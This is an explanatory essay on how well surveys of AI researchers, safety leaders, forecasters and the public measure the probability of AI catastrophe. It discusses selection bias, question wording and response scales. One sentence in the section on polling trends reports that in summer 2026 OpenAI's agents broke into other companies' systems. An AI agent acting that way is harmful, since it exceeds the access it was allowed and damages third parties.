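| People who leave | Their estimates fell before they left | Their estimates fall after they leave |

A fellowship in AI safety could test whether membership raises people's estimates of catastrophe by asking all its applicants for a probability, then asking again two years later. It would need to compare the people it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, because news about AI changes everybody's estimates. If the accepted group went from 20% to 30% and the rejected group from 20% to 28%, membership would account for only two of the ten points. The fellowship would have to collect the answers anonymously, since applicants might otherwise say what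 they thought the selectors wanted to hear. Nobody seems to have published such data.

An affiliation effect would not show that the members are biased. Medical students presumably worry more about antibiotic resistance after their training because they have learned more about it. Conformity could also increase worry, but that increase should be smaller in anonymous answers than in public ones and should fade once a person leaves the group, whereas what someone has learned should stay with them.

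### How worried the leaders of the field are

In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. The 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers was between 14% and 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

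The question did not mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would count too. Respondents also understood disempowerment in different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

Self-selection alone could produce high risk estimates among safety researchers. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 51% of researchers gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave it at least 25%. Suppose only those who put the risk at 10% or more went into AI safety, and none of them changed their estimate afterwards. About half of them (26 of every 51) would put it at 25% or more, so their median would be about 25%.

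Their mean can be worked out too. The mean for all the researchers was 18.2%. The published quartiles imply that the 49% who fell short of the cut-off averaged somewhere between 0.5% and 5.4%, so the other 51% must have averaged between

(18.2 − 0.49 × 5.4) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 30% and (18.2 − 0.49 × 0.5) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 35%.

The leaders' figures were 25% and 34%. The match is this close partly by luck, because the two surveys asked different questions more than a year apart and no field has a threshold that sharp. But it means that an affiliation effect isn't needed to explain the gap between safety leaders and AI researchers, though there may be one as well.

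One critic of the summit survey described a process that combines both effects. In the critic's account, the organisers invite people partly because they share a set of views, recommend memos by prominent holders of those views, poll the attendees, and then report that the leaders of the field agree. The organisers accepted that they had selected the group for its concern about existential risk, but replied that they had ranked most of the memos by attendees' votes and that many people had probably answered before reading any. Other critics said that the summit under-represented machine-learning academics and campaigners for a pause in AI development.

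The same attendees leaned slightly against giving more resources to reducing the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2). If they were exaggerating that danger to attract money, one would expect the opposite. They may have thought it already gets enough of the community's money compared with other risks.

An older survey covered much of the same community. In May 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations, and 44 replied. They estimated the chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median was 20% for this happening because humanity did too little technical safety research, and 30% for it happening because AI systems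 did not do what the people deploying them intended. These outcomes are broader than extinction, since a future that was pleasant but fell far short of its potential would count.

The organiser had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of the organisations would put the risk above 10%, but only 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description (58%) did so. One respondent answered 2% to both questions, and another answered 98% and 96%. Views varied more than the organiser, who belonged to the field, had expected, although MIRI's staff gave much higher answers than the rest. Either affiliation or self-selection would produce that clustering by employer.

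Membership can also push stated estimates down. In a discussion of the results, one person recalled feeling uneasy about giving honest probabilities in an earlier survey, for fear of making the community look weird. They had also twice caught themselves giving unusually low probabilities that transformative AI would arrive soon when talking to people who would have been put off by high ones.

### An audience that chose to come

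The closest thing to before-and-after data comes from a public lecture that Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave to about 180 people at Harvard in March 2026. His subject was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him and put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares analysed the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

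The audience was already far more worried than AI researchers before the lecture. Its mean estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers in 2023, a 5.3-fold difference in odds. The question told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably explains part of the gap. Another item is easier to compare because other surveys used identical wording. Before the lecture, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The audience included hardly any undergraduates, so age may matter as well as interest.

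*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean estimate of 56.9% after the event. The odds were 1.3 times what they had been before, a small change compared with the gap between this audience's estimates and those of researchers at large. Most people (54 of 89) did not change their answers. Newcomers to the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates.

| Earlier acquaintance with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in points |
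|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern suggests that hearing the case moves people more the first time than when they hear it again. The fall among experts comes from only two people. Some of the audience may also have agreed out of politeness, because they answered in the same room just after the talk, although the poll was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left unconvinced, the true average rise was smaller. Asking the same people again six months later would show how much of the rise lasted.

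Before the lecture, people who knew the arguments well were no more worried than people who barely knew them. This is poor evidence that reading the arguments has no lasting effect on worry, because everyone in the room had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Newcomers with no worries about AI had little reason to come, as did well-read people who had found the arguments weak. An audience selected in this way will look equally worried at every level of knowledge, whatever the arguments do to people in general.

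### A panel of AI-risk specialists

Selection is harder to see when researchers recruit people for their expertise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, judged 24 kinds of AI risk between September and November 2025. For 18 of the 24, the panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

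These estimates cover outcomes far less severe than extinction. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. In a large economy $100 billion is a fairly low threshold, which helps to explain why experts gave environmental harm from AI a 12% chance of catastrophe even with sensible precautions. The summit's 25% and the panel's 21.5% therefore describe very different events, so the similarity between the two figures is not meaningful.

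Saeri and colleagues could track 826 invitations to people in their database or colleagues nominated by participants, and 163 of those people (20%) completed the survey. About 109 other experts came through professional networks or a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may worry more than experts in general. Experts also rated the likelihood of only the risks they knew about, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people may be especially concerned about their own specialities.

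One result counts mildly against that last suspicion. The specialists who rated overreliance on AI and its unsafe use placed it 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but it came eighth when everyone on the panel picked their three greatest concerns. The people who had studied the problem apparently thought it less serious than their colleagues did, although severity and concern are different questions.

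The Delphi method deliberately introduces something like an affiliation effect. By the last round, participants had twice seen how the group answered and read other people's reasons. Anonymity removes much of the pressure to defer to famous colleagues, and good arguments can spread through the group. But once people have read one another's reasons, their agreement can't be treated as agreement among independent judgments. The first-round answers are better evidence of what the experts thought independently, and comparing them with the third-round answers would show how much the process had brought their views closer together.

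### Academic caution about the future

University researchers have their own professional norms. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a 2017 meeting at Asilomar, California, that brought together people from technology companies, futurists, and academic AI researchers like himself. A woman who sat down beside him began by asking when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. He writes that the academics were averse to such speculation, and traces this to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised far more than they delivered. Later researchers learned to prefer rigorous results to predictions about the future.

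The fear of seeming a crackpot came up in the interviews by Field and colleagues, which suggests that the norm still has force. A researcher at a frontier company also thought that academics avoid the subject of AI improving itself for fear of losing funding. Participants said that colleagues at their own institutions tended to think as they did. The norm could lower estimates in two ways. A researcher might privately think the risk is 10% but report much less to avoid seeming foolish. Or she might never consider the question, because nobody around her treats it as respectable, and answer a survey with something near zero.

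Anonymous answers show little sign of either. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, academics and industry researchers gave the same median, although the industry group was not mainly frontier-company staff. In the Harvard audience, answers from the 25 people in academia and the 64 from elsewhere did not differ significantly before or after the event, but academics who attend such a lecture are probably the ones least bound by the norm.

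Caution learned from errors in one direction may also mislead researchers when the errors reverse. Conitzer observes that AI used to disappoint people who expected too much of it, while in recent years some methods have worked much better than expected. The AI Impacts surveys fit this pattern, since the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance moved earlier in each new round. Unbiased forecasters should revise in either direction about equally often. But three revisions are too few to prove much, since chance alone would make all three earlier one time in eight, and each round surveyed different people. Expecting high-level machine intelligence too late would also lower only those catastrophe estimates that have a deadline.

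Conitzer also finds academics harder to sort into camps than in 2017, because many capabilities that people could once only speculate about now exist. If a norm against speculation had been holding academics' estimates down, those estimates should have risen as the subject became respectable. The median estimate among AI Impacts' respondents did double between 2023 and 2024, but new evidence and a lower response rate could also explain the rise.

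Region may matter as much as workplace. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there doubt an intelligence explosion and that Chinese companies mostly want to make money from applications. Some Europeans in the study described similar scepticism. Yet in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents with a first degree from Asia gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment than others did. Both findings can be right, because someone can doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself and still fear a catastrophe that happens some other way, and many researchers with Asian degrees work elsewhere. The interviews included only a few people who could speak about either region, so the survey deserves more weight.

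### Why selection leaves the estimate standing

Many cancer researchers chose their field because they thought cancer mattered, and nobody concludes from this that cancer is harmless. Safety researchers may likewise have chosen their field because they already thought AI was dangerous, but that doesn't show their estimates are wrong, since someone who had found good evidence of a serious danger would be likely to go and work on it. To show that the estimates are wrong, a critic needs to find a fault in the researchers' reasons.

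The comparison with cancer researchers is limited, however, because death records confirm that cancer kills many people, so nobody has to take the researchers' word for it. Outsiders who cannot follow the technical arguments about AI have little to go on except specialists' opinions, and self-selection among the specialists changes what outsiders can learn from those opinions.

Suppose that 100 students read the same arguments about AI, and that a perfect reasoner would conclude from them that the risk is 10%. Because some students make honest mistakes, thirty arrive at 3%, forty at 10% and thirty at 25%. If only those who say 25% go into AI safety, a survey of the field will give 25%, although nobody has lied or given in to pressure. If the people who build AI systems come from those who say 3%, a survey of builders will give too low a figure. The median of all 100 estimates would be correct.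 But if the arguments supported 25%, the students who joined the safety field would be the ones who judged well. An outsider who cannot assess the arguments needs the estimates of the other seventy students too, which surveys of safety researchers leave out.

Selection also makes a group's agreement weaker evidence. If people enter a field only when they put the risk above 10%, every member will put it above 10% however large or small the danger is, so their agreement on that point is no evidence about AI. The summit attendees agreed with one another more closely than AI researchers do. The odds at their upper quartile were about six times the odds at their lower quartile, compared with 33 times for the researchers in 2024. Excluding people with low estimates would narrow the spread in this way.

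Shared sources of information make matters worse. If the 59 leaders' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the formula that reduced nine alarmed builders to fewer than two independent ones would also reduce the leaders to fewer than two. A group of any size counts for at most 1/ρ independent people, where ρ is the correlation between their errors, so the limit is five at a correlation of 0.2. The true correlation is unknown, but people who read the same memos and attend the same meetings probably share many of their mistakes. Academics who learned their caution from the same history have this problem too, so their agreement that the danger is remote should be discounted in the same way.

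People who agree about the size of a danger may have different reasons. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI systems design their own successors. Everyone was sceptical, and one member withdrew because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The proposed conditions ranged from fixing computer security weaknesses to ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the members were picturing quite different futures. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had reached their worry by separate routes than if they had all relied on one argument. It would be weaker evidence if they had arrived already worried and found their scenarios afterwards.

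## How deep and how stable public worry is

Pollsters recruit people who resemble the population, whatever they think of AI, so opinion polls largely avoid the self-selection that complicates safety researchers' answers. But most of the public has given the question little thought, and someone who has never wondered whether AI could end humanity will still pick an answer if a pollster offers four. Dread or news coverage may therefore not be distorting the public's estimates of catastrophe so much as shaping answers from people who have no settled estimate.

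### What people told pollsters in September 2026

Public First, a British research company, ran the broadest of several polls on AI taken in the three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Between 13 and 15 September, it asked more than 2,000 adults online in each of six countries to choose a description of the risk that AI will destroy humanity. The poll was for Politico. Depending on the country, 55% to 65% chose "moderate" or worse, and 22% to 33% saw very little risk or none. On average, 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The share who saw at least a moderate risk was close to two thirds in the United States, Canada, Britain and France, and lower in Germany and Spain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Among Americans, 17% chose almost certain destruction,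 20% a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026).

Three American polls followed within two weeks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 adults YouGov polled on 16–18 September worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 38% of 1,202 adults very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. More respondents feared people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than AI agents doing so on their own (33%). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults held that view in a poll the research organisation NORC ran with the Associated Press on 24–28 September.

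Public worry was already high in May 2023, when 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023)). In October 2025, YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Android Central (2025) summarised the result as most Americans thinking that AI will surpass ordinary people "and maybe even one day destroy us all". Without the word "maybe", that summary would describe a different belief.

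### Possible, probable, or too fast

People who cite these polls often merge the claims that extinction from AI is possible, that it has a particular probability, and that AI development should slow down. A person who puts the chance at one in a million can truthfully agree that AI *could* threaten civilisation. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible may still want AI slowed to protect jobs. YouGov (2026) found that 64% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

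In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the exact questions that pollsters asked about the pace of AI development.

| Claim | Poll of Americans in 2026 | What people said | Share |
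|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | Quinnipiac, September | Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Probable | Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Probable | Politico, September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| Probable | Jain, May–June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Slow down | Quinnipiac, September | Stop or slow down until safety can be evaluated | 77% |
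| Slow down | AP-NORC, September | Developing too fast | 64% |
| Slow down | CBS/YouGov, September | Stop or slow down | 55% |
| Slow down | Politico, September | Pause development to reduce risks | 48% |

The answers about probability are all in words, which people interpret differently. A surgeon might call a 2% chance of a serious complication moderate, while a gambler might reserve the word for 40%. The median AI researcher in AI Impacts' latest survey, at 10%, could reasonably have ticked "moderate" or "significant". Questions about concern are even vaguer, since people can be concerned about an event because it is likely or because it would be severe. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely might still say she is very concerned about it, because nothing could be worse.

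People's views of the danger also don't fully determine what they want done about it. In the Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk and 48% chose a pause, so at least 15% saw that risk but did not choose a pause. Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, the figures were 61% and 44%.

Support for slowing down depends heavily on how the question is worded. CBS and Quinnipiac asked about a week apart, and both let people choose between stopping, slowing down, keeping the current pace and speeding up. Quinnipiac added that companies would stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives people a reason for the slowdown and implies that it will end. Quinnipiac found 77% for stopping or slowing and CBS found 55%, so the odds of choosing either option were 2.7 times as high in Quinnipiac's poll. The share for stopping outright was 30% in Quinnipiac's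 poll and 12% in CBS's. The two polls also recruited people differently, so the added clause may not explain all of the difference. Both results are compatible with majority support for slowing down, but that majority can disappear when the alternative mentions significant benefits, as in Politico's poll, where support was 48%.

Party loyalty affects the answers too. In the CBS poll, 68% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans wanted a slowdown or a stop, while Trump was publicly rejecting both. On the Politico question about the destruction of humanity, 17% of voters on each side chose "almost certainly", and the gap for "moderate" or worse was 11 points. Opinions about pace therefore seem more partisan than opinions about danger.

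### The trend since 2021

Polls with different wording cannot show a trend, but a few pollsters have repeated the same question. Since 2023, YouGov has asked how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 American adults were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives 43% for that November, MarketingProfs reports 36% for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives 37% for March 2025 and 43% for June. YouGov also tracks how many people expect AI to affect society badly. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. Gallup (2026) asks whether AI does more harm than good, and Quinnipiac asks the same about people's daily lives. The table gives percentages of Americans, with more than one figure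 where a pollster asked more than once in a year.

| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | – | – | 46, 43 | 36 | 37, 43 | – |
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov) | – | – | – | 34 | 40, 41, 47 | 46 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | – | 40 | – | 31 | 39 |
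| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | – | – | – | – | 44 | 55, 53 |

Pew's figure rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, as ChatGPT spread, and has hardly moved since, although concern has kept climbing among adults under 30 (Pew Research Center). Concern about extinction fell by 10 points between April 2023 and late 2024, then recovered 7 points by June 2025. A widely reported open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development may have raised the April 2023 reading, which came shortly after it. AI systems became much more capable while concern was falling, so the fall is hard to explain as a response to the danger itself. The lack of a disaster may have reassured people, or the story may have left the news.

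These polls are small enough that minor changes between them could be due to chance. The June 2025 poll had 1,112 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points. When two polls each have that margin, a difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is nearly 6 points or more. The rise from 37% to 43% only just meets that threshold.

It is harder to tell whether worry jumped after the incidents of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. Pew finished its latest poll on 28 June, before the incidents, and the readings for YouGov's question on extinction stop a year earlier. Only Quinnipiac asked its question both before and after the incidents. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year before (Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026)).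 In late September the figure was 53%. Sampling error could hide a rise of a few points, but there was no large jump on this question. Fear of extinction could still have risen, since people can easily become more afraid of it without expecting AI to do more harm in their daily lives.

Other comparisons hint at a change. In January, 59% of registered voters told Fox News that AI was moving too quickly, and in early October 71% told The Economist and YouGov that it was advancing too quickly. The figure was 18 points higher among Democrats in the later poll, but only 5 points higher among Republicans. The pollsters and questions differed, so these increases may reflect the polls as much as the events. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026,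 but most of that rise could have come before July.

Research on rare events predicts that people will neglect a risk between scares and worry much more after a vivid one. The fall in concern about extinction after 2023 fits the first half of this prediction. The second half remains untested, and one computer system breaking into another may not be vivid to people who don't work with such systems. Repeating YouGov's 2023 question with the same kind of sample would be a cheap test.

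### Opinions that people form on the spot

A poll percentage can stay the same while individual people change their answers. The American political scientist Philip Converse showed this in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using interviews in which the same people answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. He concluded that many respondents had no opinion and had invented an answer out of politeness or embarrassment. He called these answers non-attitudes.

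A simple model shows how much of an issue's apparent support could be noise. Let a share *s* of the public hold a settled view, and let everyone else choose a side at random each time. The share who take the same side twice is

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2.

If that is 13/20, then *s* is 0.3, so only three people in ten have a settled view. Converse found a further sign of random answering on the question of whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Answers from 1956 predicted those from 1960 about as well as they predicted those from 1958. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the link should have weakened with time.

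Applied to AI, the model suggests that little of YouGov's 43% is settled concern. If 70% of people answered at random, they would supply 35 of the 43 points, leaving only 8 points of settled concern. That share of random answers can't explain Quinnipiac's 73%, because random answers pull results towards 50%. To reach 73%, at least 46% of the public would have to be settled in their concern. These are bounds from a crude model, and nobody seems to have interviewed the same people repeatedly about AI and extinction, as Converse's test requires. The political scientist Christopher Achen also argued in 1975 that much of the instability Converse found came from vague questions, not from a lack of real opinions.

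How many people admit they have no opinion depends on how easily a poll lets them say so. In the Politico poll, 22% of Americans answered "don't know" when asked whether to pause AI development. In the Quinnipiac poll, which does not seem to have offered that answer, 4% gave no opinion on the pace of development.

Random answers distort a majority much less than answers that lean one way. One cause of such a lean is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. In an experiment by the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, about 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, while about 57% of a similar group agreed with the opposite. So at least 17% of people would apparently agree with whichever statement they were given. Most AI polls avoid the agree-or-disagree format, but a question about how concerned people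 are that AI could threaten human survival still mentions only one possibility. A better design would ask a random half of the sample how confident they are that AI will never threaten human survival.

YouGov draws its respondents from volunteers who sign up to take surveys for rewards, and some click through without reading. An experiment Pew published in 2024 found that 12% of such volunteers under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Careless respondents could account for part of the 17% who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. They might also help explain why 49% of people who told YouGov in 2024 that they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, against 36% overall, though real knowledge may have worried some of them. Carelessness cannot account for most of the public's unease, because NORC and Pew recruit their panels by random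 sampling and both found that a majority gave the worried answer.

Some evidence suggests that survey answers about AI risk are not just random. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed an American survey from 2023 and found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing it down or banning some of it, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Random answers would not produce this pattern, but a general dislike of AI could, because it could affect all of a person's answers to the same questionnaire.

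YouGov also asked about extinction caused by "a technology" instead of AI, and found 41% concerned and 45% not very or not at all concerned. AI is a technology, so anyone who worries about AI ending the human race should also worry about a technology doing so, and the share concerned should be at least as high as it was for AI. It was 2 points lower than the 43% who were concerned about AI in June 2025, which is well within the margin of error. The answers thus stayed about the same under the new wording, though people may have had AI in mind both times.

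### From 5% to one in 15 million

Changing the response scale affects people's answers far more than changing a few words. In a study published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that runs forecasting tournaments, asked college-educated members of the public for the chance of human extinction. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of about 5%. Others saw a list of rare events with known odds and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million.

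The two answers are equivalent to odds of 1:19 and roughly 1:15,000,000, which differ by a factor of about 800,000. Different wordings in AI Impacts' survey changed researchers' odds by a factor of only 2.1.

The 5% may be an extreme case of flattening by people with no practice at expressing tiny chances. If so, the second answer is better, because writing "1 in 10 million" takes no more effort than writing "1 in 20" and the reference events show what such a number means.

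But the list of rare events is also a hint, because someone who has just read the odds of dying by lightning may conclude that extinction is similarly unlikely without having considered AI, pandemics or nuclear war. A list of more common misfortunes, such as house fires or divorce, would presumably have produced higher answers. The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result does not show how much each contributed, or which median is closer to the truth.

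Neither number fits people's other answers well. Someone who firmly believed in a 5% chance of extinction would probably rank it among the world's largest problems. A chance of 1 in 15 million means about 530 expected deaths, fewer than die on the world's roads in a day, and hardly a reason to hold back an industry. The public wants AI slowed, which fits the higher figure, though people also have other reasons to want that. But it gives the issue low priority, which fits the lower figure. The simplest conclusion is that most people don't have a number in mind.

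Changing the answer format shifted the public's estimate by a factor of 800,000. If dread tripled someone's odds, that error would be trivial by comparison. Hilliard and colleagues try to explain why the public overrates the danger, but the public's estimate is too poorly defined for anyone to say whether it is too high. The experiment does not show that AI researchers' estimates would shift as much. Researchers are more used to numbers, but they would have to answer in both formats before anyone could say how much their median depends on the percentage scale.

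### Worry that rarely becomes a priority

Only 6% of voters in the poll that Jain describes put AI among their two most important issues. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction from AI likely, and a quarter thought so but left AI out of their top two. That leaves only about 2% who thought extinction likely and also ranked AI as a top issue, which is about 7% of those who expect extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Expecting extinction made almost no difference to whether a voter ranked AI as a top issue.

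AI ranked higher in a larger poll. In June 2026 Public First questioned more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media (2026)). The time frame probably explains some of the difference from the American result, since voters thinking about the next election have more pressing worries. "AI development" also covers concerns other than catastrophe, such as lost jobs and fake videos. A stricter test than either poll would ask people to name the country's main problems without offering a list. Listing AI reminds people of it, so an open question would probably produce a lower figure.

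People's feelings are also milder than a belief in likely extinction would suggest. In YouGov's poll of 31 March to 2 April 2026, respondents could choose any number of words for how they felt about advances in AI. The most common choices were "cautious" (54%) and "concerned" (47%). Only 23% chose "scared", the same share as "hopeful", so most of the public does not dread AI if dread means terror.

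Worry has not kept people from using AI. The share of Americans who use it at least weekly rose from 32% in June 2025 to 37% in spring 2026, while the share who expected it to have bad effects on society barely changed (47% and 46%). In a YouGov survey of Americans for Yahoo, 58% had used a chatbot, and 85% of those had found it helpful. Users view AI more favorably than other people do. In June 2025, only 27% of weekly users expected negative effects on society, which implies about 56% among everyone else. But in the Rutgers survey, daily users were about as likely to describe themselves as worried (48%) as Americans overall (half).

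An effect on votes is harder to find. Extinction is one theme among several in the 2026 midterm campaign, and the argument over AI has focused on data centres, which affect people's electricity bills and neighbourhoods. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, says that opposition to them now dominates the election season. It also reports that 68% of likely voters supported a bill that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. However, supporting a bill in a poll takes little effort and does not show that anyone would change their vote over it.

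### Why low priority does not prove insincerity

People may mean what they say about extinction despite these facts, because belief leads to action only when action seems useful. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A voter who fears AI but sees no difference between the parties on it has no reason to vote on that issue, and might sensibly rank it below one where her vote could matter.

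Giving up chatbots would be even less effective. Suppose a woman puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and believes that it would fall to 5% if 100 million users all gave up AI. Her own share of that reduction is

0.05 ÷ 100,000,000,

or one in two billion. She would lose a tool she finds helpful every day in exchange for almost nothing, so keeping it is consistent with believing every word of her answer. People who worry about climate change still drive to work for the same reason.

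Timing also affects whether people see a danger as a national problem. Hardly anyone names death as the country's main problem, though everyone expects to die. People tend to reserve that description for problems that are growing, that governments could solve, and that already affect someone they know. Jain and his colleagues think that worry about AI stays theoretical while voters cannot see the effects in their own lives, and that a crisis could change this quickly. They compare AI to abortion, where polls before 2022 gave little sign of how badly the end of the constitutional right would hurt the Republicans.

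This reply shows only that people can sincerely hold a belief and still give the issue low priority. People with no settled view would also give it low priority, so the reply doesn't show that the belief is firm. A pollster could test this by asking the same people again after some months, since a firm belief should produce the same answer more often than an invented one. Pollsters could also ask what people would sacrifice. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, but respondents had to give up nothing themselves. A question that combined slower development with, say, more expensive services or later medical advances would show how much people would give up for safety.

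## The gap between AI experts and trained forecasters

Superforecasters regularly estimate probabilities and have a record of doing it well, whereas most people have no settled estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about an eighth of the figure that AI experts gave. Critics of high estimates tend to treat the difference as a measure of how much bias has inflated the experts' answers. The institute has since studied the cause of the gap several times.

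### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interview an economist who helped run the tournament in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

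Each participant first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, who could be from any field, and revised their answers. Next the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words. They all used the same definitions, and the one for an AI-caused existential catastrophe was about three pages long.

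Forecasting tournaments normally pay participants for accuracy. This doesn't work for questions that won't be resolved until 2100, especially when one possible outcome is that nobody is alive to be paid. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had described this problem a few months before the tournament. The tournament instead offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. The organizers hoped that people who weigh evidence well can predict what other careful people will conclude.

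The table shows the forecasts for the period to 2100. In the last column, the experts' odds are divided by the superforecasters'.

| Event by 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 8.1 |
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2% | 6.7 |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.5 |
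| Natural events such as asteroids cause human extinction | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year | 25% | 2–3% | 11–16 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that experts and trained forecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. Measured in odds, they were nearly as far apart on nuclear extinction as on AI. Only about ten nuclear experts took part, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the cause of the gap is not specific to AI.

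The two groups agreed about asteroids, where geological records show how often impacts have happened, and both evidently used those records. So experts can state very small probabilities when they have grounds for them. This doesn't rule out flattening in the AI answers, since neither group had such records for AI. The percentage format may also have raised both groups' answers, as it raised the public's, although an institute employee commenting on the results thought it had affected the participants less than it affected the public.

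According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that the two groups would pool their strengths and converge. Few people changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants were ideal reasoners, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm their views, as people may do when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were.

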